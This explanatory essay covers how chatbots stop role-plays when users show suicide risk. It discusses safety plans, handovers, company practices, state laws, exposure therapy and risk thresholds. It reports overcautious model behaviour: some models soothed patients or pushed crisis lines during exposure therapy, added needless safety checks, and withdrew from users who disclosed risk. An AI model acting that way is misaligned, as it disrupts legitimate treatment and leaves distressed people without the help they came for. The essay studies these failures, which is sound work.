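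When the model drops its character's voice, the user may still be in character. Mara was speaking as herself, so she has little or no role to leave, but someone who has spent an hour writing as Tomas, the despairing teacher, may need more help. The model could ask what Tomas believes that the user doesn't. If the user can't think of anything, the model should ask about safety again. In a crisis, though, the model must ask whether the user is in danger before asking how they differ from Tomas.

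Handling a stop is harder in companion apps because the character may be the user's closest confidant. Saltz and Leibowicz use the term "withdrawal distress" for the acute distress some people feel when an AI companion becomes unavailable, and compare it to the loss of a relationship. After a stop, the system should say whether the companion and the old conversations still exist, and the companion shouldn't beg the user to come back.

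If the scene later resumes with the safety conversation still in the model's input, Mara's "brother" could bring up her suicidal thoughts during an argument about money. To prevent this, the code can remove the safety conversation from the character's input while still passing it to the risk classifier.

Nobody seems to have tested whether de-roling by a model makes users feel better. The case for it is that drama therapists use it and that a name, a colour change and one question take less than a minute.

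### Safety plans and supported handovers

A safety plan is a document that a person and a helper write together. It lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people who can support them and emergency contacts. It also covers how to keep anything the person might use to hurt themselves out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to "call 988" is not a safety plan.

Mara's plan might begin by noting that she stops answering messages when things get bad. It could then list a walk with her dog, Ana's number, her doctor and the crisis line. A model can ask for these details and write them down, but a plan full of generic advice about warm baths wouldn't be specific to her. She also needs a copy outside the app, since the app may be closed or blocked when she needs the plan. Clinicians normally make these plans with their patients, so a plan Mara made with a chatbot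 may not have the same benefits.

With a bare referral, the user gets a number and has to call, wait, and explain everything again to a stranger. In a supported handover, which clinicians call a "warm handoff", the first helper connects the person to the next one and passes on what that helper needs to know. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2023 study from a children's clinic in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The clinic had mental-health services on site, so a therapist could be a short walk away. The result is also a correlation, and families who agreed to meet the therapist may already have been keener on treatment.

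A chatbot cannot call in a nearby colleague. The closest equivalent would be a button that opens a chat with a crisis counsellor, with the model still available until the counsellor answers. The model could also write a short summary for the counsellor, which the user reads and edits before sending. This review matters because monitoring can make people more guarded. For the same reason, Kang suggests giving therapists indicators derived from the conversation instead of the full transcript.

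In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among young people, calls for chatbots to offer safety planning within the chat, one-tap links to real people, and a follow-up after 24 to 72 hours. A follow-up could reach someone after the worst has passed, when planning is easier. But it requires the company to keep a record of the crisis, and a parent or partner could see the message on the user's phone. Companies should let users choose whether to receive a follow-up and how it is worded.

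Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the call will lead to a police visit or involuntary hospitalization. This fear can be especially strong in minority groups at higher risk of police violence. UMass Chan Medical School's *Use of AI* cautions against sending police or an ambulance based on an AI's assessment. If most of a detector's flags are wrong, acting on them this way would send police to people who were never in danger. A model can make a call less frightening by explaining who answers, what they usually ask and when they might involve emergency services.

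Supported handovers were still rare in early 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that passed users at risk of suicide directly to human support. Participants at Partnership on AI's March workshop, who included staff from several major AI companies, called the handover a core and largely unsolved design problem.

### OLMo's disappearing invitations

Staying available may be the step models are most likely to skip. In July 2025, 43 US mental-health professionals and trainees talked to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the study *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past suicide attempt. The participants put each disclosure into their own words, then recorded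 whether the reply did five things.

| What the reply did | How often |
|---|---|
| Expressed empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| Encouraged the user to reach out to someone | Nearly always |
| Named a specific resource | 41% |
| Invited the user to keep talking about the problem | 14% |
| Explicitly acknowledged the risk | On the first turn, from 27% for past suicidal ideation to 85% for past self-injury |

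OLMo became less likely to invite the person to keep talking as the conversation went on. When the latest message mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Meanwhile, the odds that OLMo would acknowledge the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns.

The team interprets this as withdrawal in response to risk, but OLMo may stop inviting people to continue after several turns on any subject. Every message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer, and the experiment had no equally long harmless conversations for comparison. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1% to 23% for the first turn and 0.1% to 3.5% for the seventh. The five clients covered only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors.

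OLMo-2-32b was comparable to GPT-4o mini, so it is far behind current models, but other models of its time had a similar weakness. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 evaluation of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Grok 3 and Llama in which few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Developers can test newer models with the same five criteria, and should add a harmless conversation of the same length to separate the effect of risk from that of length.

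### Abandonment or a prolonged crisis

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may never have told anyone else. If the chatbot then starts replying with only a phone number, the person may conclude that honesty drives people away. The OLMo team argues that such a change can feel like stigma. Speaking to Crisis Now, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, described the usual chatbot reply as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Tech Policy Press' *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* argues that blanket refusals to discuss mental health could also leave people alone in a crisis.

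However, a chatbot that is good company late at night gives people a reason not to wake a friend. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone could delay human help, and that some product features encouraged teenagers to keep chatting during a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards weaken in long conversations, so a person who talks to a chatbot for three hours in a crisis may depend heavily on it after it has become less reliable. Sophie Rottenberg confided in "Harry", but her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal.

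These arguments leave room for a model that keeps talking with the user while trying to involve another person. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), the clinician Dr Whiteside said that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges to human support. After a stop, a model could keep replying but decline to restart the story or begin an unrelated one. Every few messages, it would ask again who could be with the user and what makes contacting them difficult, since someone who rejects a hotline might agree to text a cousin.

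Whether a chatbot should end the conversation after stopping a role-play depends mainly on what people do when it no longer replies. Ending it could be the safer choice if most of them contacted another person, but a very bad choice if most sat alone with their thoughts. There seems to be no good evidence about which is more common. Until there is, continuing to talk about safety is easier to defend than closing the chat, because a user can still contact somebody while the chat is open.

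If the conversation continues after a stop and the model's replies begin to encourage hopelessness, the system should replace them with tested text, even if that text is duller, and show the user how to reach human help.

### What companies do

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* groups company responses into six common types of intervention. The accompanying primer by Saltz and Leibowicz describes practices at individual companies, and four of these practices apply directly to what happens after a stop. The table also includes supported handover, which companies had not yet built.

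| Response | What it requires | Evidence for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis number or banner | A detector and correct numbers for the user's location | It gives access to trained people, but only if the user makes contact |
| Blocking the reply and redirecting the user | A filter | Users tend to find abrupt stops dismissive |
| A supportive conversation that encourages professional care | A model that stays safe over many turns | It fits clinical guidance, but safeguards can weaken |
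| A grounding exercise | A short script and a user who can follow it | Related skills form part of DBT, which reduces suicide attempts as a full treatment |
| A supported handover | A person or service that can respond at once | It outperformed electronic referral in the children's clinic |

A banner is the easiest response to add and leaves the most work to the user. A grounding exercise may calm someone enough to make a call, but the strong evidence for DBT comes from a course of treatment with trained clinicians and doesn't show that one exercise on a phone works. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that models' crisis replies were often formulaic and poorly suited to the user's context.

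Saltz and Leibowicz summarised OpenAI's approach in February 2026 as a combination of sympathy, grounding exercises, crisis lines and encouragement to seek professional care. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT about self-harm. ChatGPT declined, asked whether the user was safe, gave the 988 number and offered to find a crisis line for another country. It also suggested moving dangerous objects out of reach and invited the user to say what had made the day so hard. This single reply covers most of the sequence, but one example isn't enough to establish how reliably ChatGPT does this or whether it would do the same during a role-play. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

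Google's policy for Gemini is more abrupt. If a prompt is highly likely to involve suicide or self-harm, the system is supposed to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. But in the primer's example from the same month, Gemini answered a self-harm question with sympathy and several coping suggestions, so the strict response evidently didn't apply to every such message.

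Under Anthropic's published protocol, a detector in the Claude.ai consumer app triggers a banner that leads to phone, text or chat services in the user's region, through its partner ThroughLine. Claude is meant to remain supportive while encouraging contact with people. The banner also appears when users ask how to help someone else or work on fiction that centres on suicide. The protocol doesn't require Claude to leave the role, so a novelist writing about Tomas could get the banner and carry on with the chapter, which seems a sensible compromise. The protocol describes detection in Anthropic's own app, so the banner may not appear in a game that a developer builds on Claude.

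Character.AI, whose "therapist" characters Hengesbach and Winters tested, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. That would remove the kind of role-play that Sewell Setzer engaged in during the last months of his life.

Other companies set different age limits. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. Saltz and Leibowicz list parental controls for users aged 13 and under at Google, and separate teen protections at OpenAI. All of these depend on knowing the user's age, and children can often give a false one, so a stop condition that protects only users who say they are minors will miss some minors.

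### What the law requires

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require a protocol that detects suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

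The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such statements, and also requires a referral.

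| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Needed to trigger the referral notice | Stated explicitly |
| Referral to a crisis service | Yes | Yes |
| Ending or leaving a role-play | No | No |
| Annual reporting | From 1 July 2027 | Not among the safety and notification duties |
| Reminders during long use | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours for all users |

Both laws would allow an operator to show a crisis notice while the scene continues. Mara's "brother" could go on calling her selfish while the crisis number stayed at the top of the screen. New York's reminder comes a little closer to de-roling. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours. But the reminder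 follows a fixed schedule and doesn't include a check on how the user is doing.

California requires operators to report each year how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for dealing with suicidal ideation. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from these reports. The count will be hard to interpret because a rise could come from more people in danger, better detection, or more false alarms triggered by fiction. It also won't show whether anyone reached a counsellor. California's SB 243 also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, though Tobey and colleagues mention this requirement only for Hawaii.

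Neither law's safety duties mention role-play, so coverage depends on the product. SB 243 applies to systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This clearly includes a companion app that plays a boyfriend, but probably not a tool for a single job-interview rehearsal. The law exempts video-game characters only if they are limited to the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm. Reverie's virtual therapist couldn't use that exemption, although a court might have to decide whether the game sustains a relationship. SB 243 also doesn't specify whether a user "expresses" suicidal ideation by writing a line for Tomas.

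New York's law covers sustained, personalised conversations that simulate a human relationship, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Hawaii's governor signed the state's law on 14 July 2026. The law took effect on approval. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001* (2026) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to respond to suicidal ideation with a referral to a crisis service. For known minors, the chatbot must either show a permanent notice that it is an AI or give a reminder at the start of each session and at least once an hour. The hourly reminder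 must also suggest a break. The definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so it includes a companion's role-play but may not include a single rehearsal. The law also prohibits companions from posing as mental health professionals, which could affect a "therapist" character before any stop condition applies.

The 2027 laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define chatbots more broadly, covering those that simulate human conversation, so they are more likely to include a one-off rehearsal. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response when signs of crisis are severe or keep returning. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, directs operators to draw on clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot intervenes when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, a situation that a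 hotline number alone does not address. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon will also require annual filings and let individuals sue.

On 10 September 2026, California's governor also signed bills that include limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A session limit is a stop condition triggered by time, so it can take effect just after a 15-year-old has answered yes to a question about suicide. Developers who build such a limit should end the role-play on time but, as far as the law allows, keep the safety conversation open until the child has reached someone.

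## When stopping interrupts useful work

When a child has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, the safety conversation needs to continue. Some therapies also require continuing the scene while a patient is shaking and crying, because the distress is part of the treatment.

### Why a therapist raises distress

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which patients repeatedly revisit the memory of a traumatic event and safe situations they have avoided since. According to the review *Treating PTSD*, the American Psychological Association and the US departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense strongly recommend it. The treatment is based on the idea that avoidance keeps the disorder going. A woman who changes the subject whenever someone mentions her car crash feels better for a moment, but she never learns that she can bear the memory.

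The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Prolonged Exposure Therapy for PTSD* (2022), a set of handouts for clinicians, explains how a session works. Ruth, an invented patient who survived that crash, closes her eyes and describes it in the first person and present tense, with what she sees, hears and feels. If the story takes ten minutes, she repeats it until 20 to 45 minutes have passed. The therapist says little, but about every five minutes he asks her to rate her distress from 0 to 100. She gives a number and goes straight back to the story. Afterward, they discuss the experience for 10 to 20 minutes.

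Before any of this, Ruth matches points on the scale to events in her life unrelated to the trauma. Her 50 might be a job interview. These reference points make her numbers comparable from week to week, though not with another patient's.

In *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy*, patients in standard imaginal exposure reported an average peak distress of 88 out of 100, while those who used a graduated version peaked at 75 for their worst event. The level rule from Daniel's rehearsal triggers a stop at 8 out of 10, so it would interrupt a typical session of standard treatment.

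*Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* describes a treatment in which patients practise in real situations and stay until their distress has fallen by half, rather than leaving when it is high. Someone who leaves a crowded shop when their distress peaks learns that leaving brought relief. If a therapist calms Ruth down when her distress is at 85, she may likewise conclude that the memory was too dangerous to finish.

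Experts disagree about how much exposure is necessary. *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that exposures of 10 to 20 minutes may work as well as longer ones, and that some newer therapies have patients move in and out of the memory. A system that interrupts every time the patient gets upset could ruin a course of treatment, though one early interruption probably doesn't.

### When a human therapist would still step in

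Therapists want a patient to engage with the memory while staying aware of the present. Some patients lose that awareness. They have flashbacks, or they dissociate, losing their normal sense of themselves or their surroundings. *Computer-Assisted In Sensu Exposure for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* cites evidence that dissociation impedes the learning that exposure depends on, so continuing would be painful without much benefit.

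The therapist can usually reduce the intensity without ending the exercise. The Center for Deployment Psychology suggests that the patient open their eyes and switch to the past tense. The therapist can talk more, ask for less detail or move the story forward. For an especially agitated patient, the handouts also suggest slow breathing and holding a grounding object. A model could copy several of these steps. Asking Ruth to write "the car was spinning" instead of "the car is spinning" would interrupt her much less than ending the scene.

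Some dangers rule out the exercise. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Prolonged Exposure FAQs Patient Appropriateness* excludes people who feel imminently suicidal or homicidal, or who injure themselves in high-risk ways. Training material from Kognito adds current psychosis and a high current risk of assault, for example from a violent spouse. A patient with a violent spouse is right to be afraid, and she needs a safe place to live before she works on learning that a memory can't hurt her.

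Suicidal thoughts without intent usually don't exclude a patient from exposure therapy. *Changes in Comorbid Conditions After Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* describes a trial with rape survivors in which the share of exposure patients reporting any suicidal ideation fell from about 24% to 10% during treatment. The trial excluded women with suicidal intent, so it supports continuing treatment with similar patients but doesn't show what to do in an acute crisis.

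The evidence on short-term effects is more limited. *Effectiveness and feasibility of Narrative Exposure Therapy (NET)*, a pilot with 11 patients who had both PTSD and borderline personality disorder, found no significant difference in suicidal urges between days with and without sessions. But the average was higher on session days (2.04 versus 1.34), and a pilot this small could easily miss a real increase.

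Human therapists can also be too cautious. *Prolonged Exposure Consultant Training Program* (Sherrill, Zwiebach and colleagues, 2020) includes a questionnaire about therapists' reservations, with one item on whether it is unethical to evoke distress in clients on purpose. In its sample transcript, the exposure ends with the patient's distress still at 60 out of 100, so a good session doesn't have to end with the patient calm.

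### How four models responded to remembered trauma

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (April 2026), Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues tested whether language models can tolerate this kind of distress in a patient. They took 250 moments from synthetic exposure-therapy conversations and had four models write the therapist's next reply. Three other models scored the replies on several measures, including whether each reply acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it was therapeutically appropriate, meaning close to what a therapist following the treatment would say.

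All four models acknowledged distress well, with average scores of 0.91 to 1.00, but their appropriateness scores fell as the scenarios became more severe.

| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Crisis-adjacent (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

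The remaining 57 scenarios showed distress short of a crisis, and the models scored between 0.69 and 0.95 on them.

The most common fault was calming the patient during the memory, for example by asking them to breathe slowly and feel their feet on the floor. Models also recommended crisis lines during the exercise. The judges flagged 139 such replies from Gemini and two from Sonnet, so a model can evidently tell the situations apart much of the time.

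Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a present emergency. In one scenario, a client recalls being held hostage and hearing sirens. The reference reply is a question about how the gunman reacts, which keeps the story moving. Gemini's reply was advice to follow the authorities' instructions and, if possible, get somewhere safe. The judges found 49 replies with this kind of confusion.

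The mistake is understandable if one looks only at the last message, because the treatment asks patients to talk as if the event were happening now. But the earlier turns made clear that this was therapy. A risk classifier that receives single messages would make the same mistake with a better excuse, because it doesn't receive the earlier turns.

Suhas and colleagues also gave the models 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring, which means checking and rewriting an unhelpful thought. All four did well, with overall scores between 0.93 and 0.96. The team then made 29 harder variants by adding a line about thoughts of self-harm to everyday problems such as housework or sleep. On these, GPT-OSS's completion rate fell from 92% to 71%. Sonnet still did the exercises but often added a safety check at the end, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Scores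 for Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

It is debatable whether Sonnet did anything wrong here. Suhas and colleagues argue that a safety check makes the therapist seem more worried about liability than about the work. But the client in these variants has just mentioned thoughts of hurting themselves. A therapist hearing this for the first time would surely ask about it, and a stop condition like Mara's would require asking. If anything, Sonnet asked too late, after helping with the housework. The two models that the study calls robust carried on without a safety check that the judges could detect.

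### Whether safety training is to blame

Companies train models to reassure people, reduce distress and point them to help. Suhas and colleagues argue, including in their title, that this training makes models bad at therapies that require patients to feel distress. The calming replies fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it included no model without safety training and didn't test any model before and after that training.

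The results across the two tasks also complicate the claim that safety training causes both problems. Qwen and Gemini interrupted the exposure exercises but not the cognitive ones, while Sonnet did nearly the reverse. If the claim is right, the effect of safety training must depend heavily on the model and the task. GPT-OSS's failures may have a more ordinary cause. Some of its replies broke off mid-sentence or were empty. The team interprets this as avoidance of distressing content, but an output length limit or a technical fault could produce the same thing.

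The instructions could also explain part of the result. The prompt for the cognitive exercises included instructions to stay in the therapist's role and to leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent. The paper doesn't include the prompt for the exposure test, so readers can't tell how clearly it described the task as prolonged exposure. If the models were only instructed to support a distressed person, offering comfort would be a reasonable response.

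The lowest scores come from six scenarios. With three judges, each model received 18 verdicts at that level, so a score of 0.22 corresponds to four approvals and 0.33 to six. The paper also reports these scores inconsistently, giving Sonnet 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The 175 crisis-adjacent scenarios are much better evidence, and they show a real but smaller decline.

It's also unclear what "imminent risk" means in the study. The category was for acute suicidal ideation or self-harm, and GPT-5.4 chose which scenarios belonged in it. It included the hostage memory, although the client was describing the past, so it may have made a milder version of Gemini's mistake. If a patient were at imminent risk of suicide, a therapist should stop the exposure, so it is strange to reward a model for continuing.

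No clinicians rated the replies, and no patients took part. The model judges agreed only weakly about appropriateness (kappa of 0.27). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because Opus judged the replies as exposure therapy and GPT-5.4 judged them as general support. The standard is also open to dispute, because the study treats "you are safe" as a violation of the treatment, while the Center for Deployment Psychology lists "you're safe here with me" among the things a therapist may say when a patient needs reassurance.

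The study is still good evidence that several models soothe patients when the treatment calls for waiting. To test whether safety training is the cause, researchers could compare one model before and after that training, give both versions the same explicit instructions, and have exposure therapists rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

### Weighing a false alarm against a missed case

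Designers need a way to decide how much suspicion justifies a stop. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. These are costs to the user, in any unit, as long as both use the same one. If the system stops, the user was safe with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it continues, the expected cost is p × M. Stopping is better when

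p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for stopping is 1 / (1 + 200), or about 0.5%. At that threshold, the system should stop even though about 199 of every 200 stops would be false alarms. A detector whose flags are right only one time in eight, as in the earlier example with 100,000 users, can therefore still be worth acting on.

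Doctors use the same rule. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example on testing for ovarian cancer. It gives unnecessary surgery a harm score of 5 and an undetected cancer 95. A detected cancer still scores 15, because some patients fare badly even after early detection. Treating a real case therefore lowers the harm by 80, and surgery is justified when the risk of cancer is above 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

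The subtraction matters for chatbots because M should count only the harm that the stop would prevent. If the stop only offers a phone number that few people call, and so prevents a tenth of the harm, M falls from 200 to 20 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. A useless interruption is hard to justify at any level of risk, so a developer who improves the handover can justify interrupting at a lower risk.

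Nobody has measured the ratio, so 200 is an assumption. A ratio of 50 would put the threshold at 2%, and a ratio of 1,000 would lower it to 0.1%, below OpenAI's 0.15% estimate of suicidal intent among ChatGPT users. Under the formula, the system would then question every user without waiting for a trigger. Some designers might accept that as a routine question at the start of a scene, but few would want it on every turn. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients value outcomes differently and that the patients' view ultimately matters more, so there is reason to ask users how harmful they find interruptions.

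The rule also requires the detector's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that among 100 conversations scored at 2%, about two users should be in danger. Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.5 may mean a risk of 5% or of 90%. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) complain that researchers who predict suicide have almost entirely overlooked calibration. A developer who hasn't checked a detector's calibration can't apply a 0.5% risk threshold to its scores.

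### A low threshold for questions and a high one for endings

A single threshold for "stopping" hides large differences between actions. The table uses invented values for the downsides of each action, and each action prevents the same harm when the danger is real.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the role and ask a direct question | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
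| End the role-play for the day | 20 | 200 | 9.1% |
| Send emergency services | 200 | 200 | 50% |

An unnecessary question takes a minute, but ending the role-play unnecessarily deprives the user of the rehearsal and can feel like abandonment. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous. A question alone surely prevents less harm than the value used in the table, but even at half that value, the threshold for asking would be only 1%.

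The question also gives the system better information for the next decision. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user is in danger, which is high enough to justify asking but too low to justify ending the scene. Suppose also that 80% of users in danger give a worrying answer, compared with 5% of the others. After a worrying answer, the risk is about 25% and the system should end the scene. After a reassuring one, it is about 0.4% and the scene can continue. People do conceal suicidal thoughts, so the 80% may be too high, but asking still gives the system an option between ignoring a remark and closing the app.

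Health economists have found similar differences between real treatments. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled the use of software in US clinics to find patients at risk of suicide. Safety planning with follow-up phone calls costs about $96 per patient and would be worth offering if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy prevents far more attempts but costs $1,088, so the threshold rises to 1.7%. These thresholds are averages over everyone flagged, and the costs behind them are mostly financial. A chatbot's false alarms damage trust and interrupt work, and those harms are harder to express in money.

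Even a brief question is more disruptive during exposure than during small talk, because it pulls the patient out of the memory. Ruth's therapist can disrupt the work less by asking for a distress rating, which Ruth can give without stopping. A model could do the same. But the same rating could reflect a painful memory or a wish to die, so the model would still need to ask about suicide before and after the exercise, and whenever her words suggested present danger.

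### With a therapist and without one

Supervision changes both sides of the formula. If a therapist is watching and would catch nine out of ten cases that the software misses, the expected harm from each missed case falls from 200 to 20. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the scene. We assume that an interruption does five times as much damage in exposure therapy as in an ordinary rehearsal.

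| Scene | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rehearsal, user alone | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Exposure, user alone | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Exposure, therapist watching | 5 | 20 | 20% |

With these invented figures, the risk threshold for stopping should be about eight times as high when a therapist is watching. Similarly, Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that a clinician might use a higher threshold for psychiatric admission when a patient has plenty of social support, but a model rarely has information about whether anyone is near the user.

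The middle row shouldn't reassure anybody who offers exposure without supervision. The formula sets the threshold, but the user's actual risk may also be higher, because no clinician has screened out people in acute danger. A text-based model also can't detect much of what a therapist watches for. If Ruth stops typing for four minutes, the model can't tell whether she is crying in a way that helps, dissociating, or away from her keyboard.

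Patients can get worse during treatment before they improve. *Feasibility of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for patients with PTSD and psychosis* reports on three patients whose symptoms all rose temporarily. Two had suicidal thoughts in response to distress, and one relapsed into alcohol abuse. All three improved to some degree, but they had a clinic that could respond to such problems.

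The best answer to the complaint that cautious models ruin therapy is that an unsupervised user has no therapist to catch what the model misses. A response that would be clumsy in Ruth's session may be sensible for a stranger who types the same words into a general chatbot.

Patients do some exposure exercises alone. In prolonged exposure, they listen to recordings of their sessions at home every day, but a therapist has prepared them and will see them again. Remote treatment can also include support. In *Condensed Internet-delivered prolonged exposure provided soon after trauma*, four psychologists supported 95% of the participants and supervised students supported the rest. Wang and colleagues, whose chatbot writes scripts of feared social situations, want the experience to stay within a tolerable range, which is easier to judge when someone is watching.

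Developers could therefore keep the higher threshold for products in which a clinician has screened the user, switched on the exercise and agreed to monitor it. A user's remark that they have a therapist isn't enough, since the therapist may not be available at the time. If someone using a general chatbot suddenly writes that the car is spinning and they can't move, the model should ask one plain question, "Is this happening now, or are you remembering it?" If it's a memory, the model can listen and help them plan how to tell a therapist about it, without asking them to close their eyes and go through it again from the beginning.
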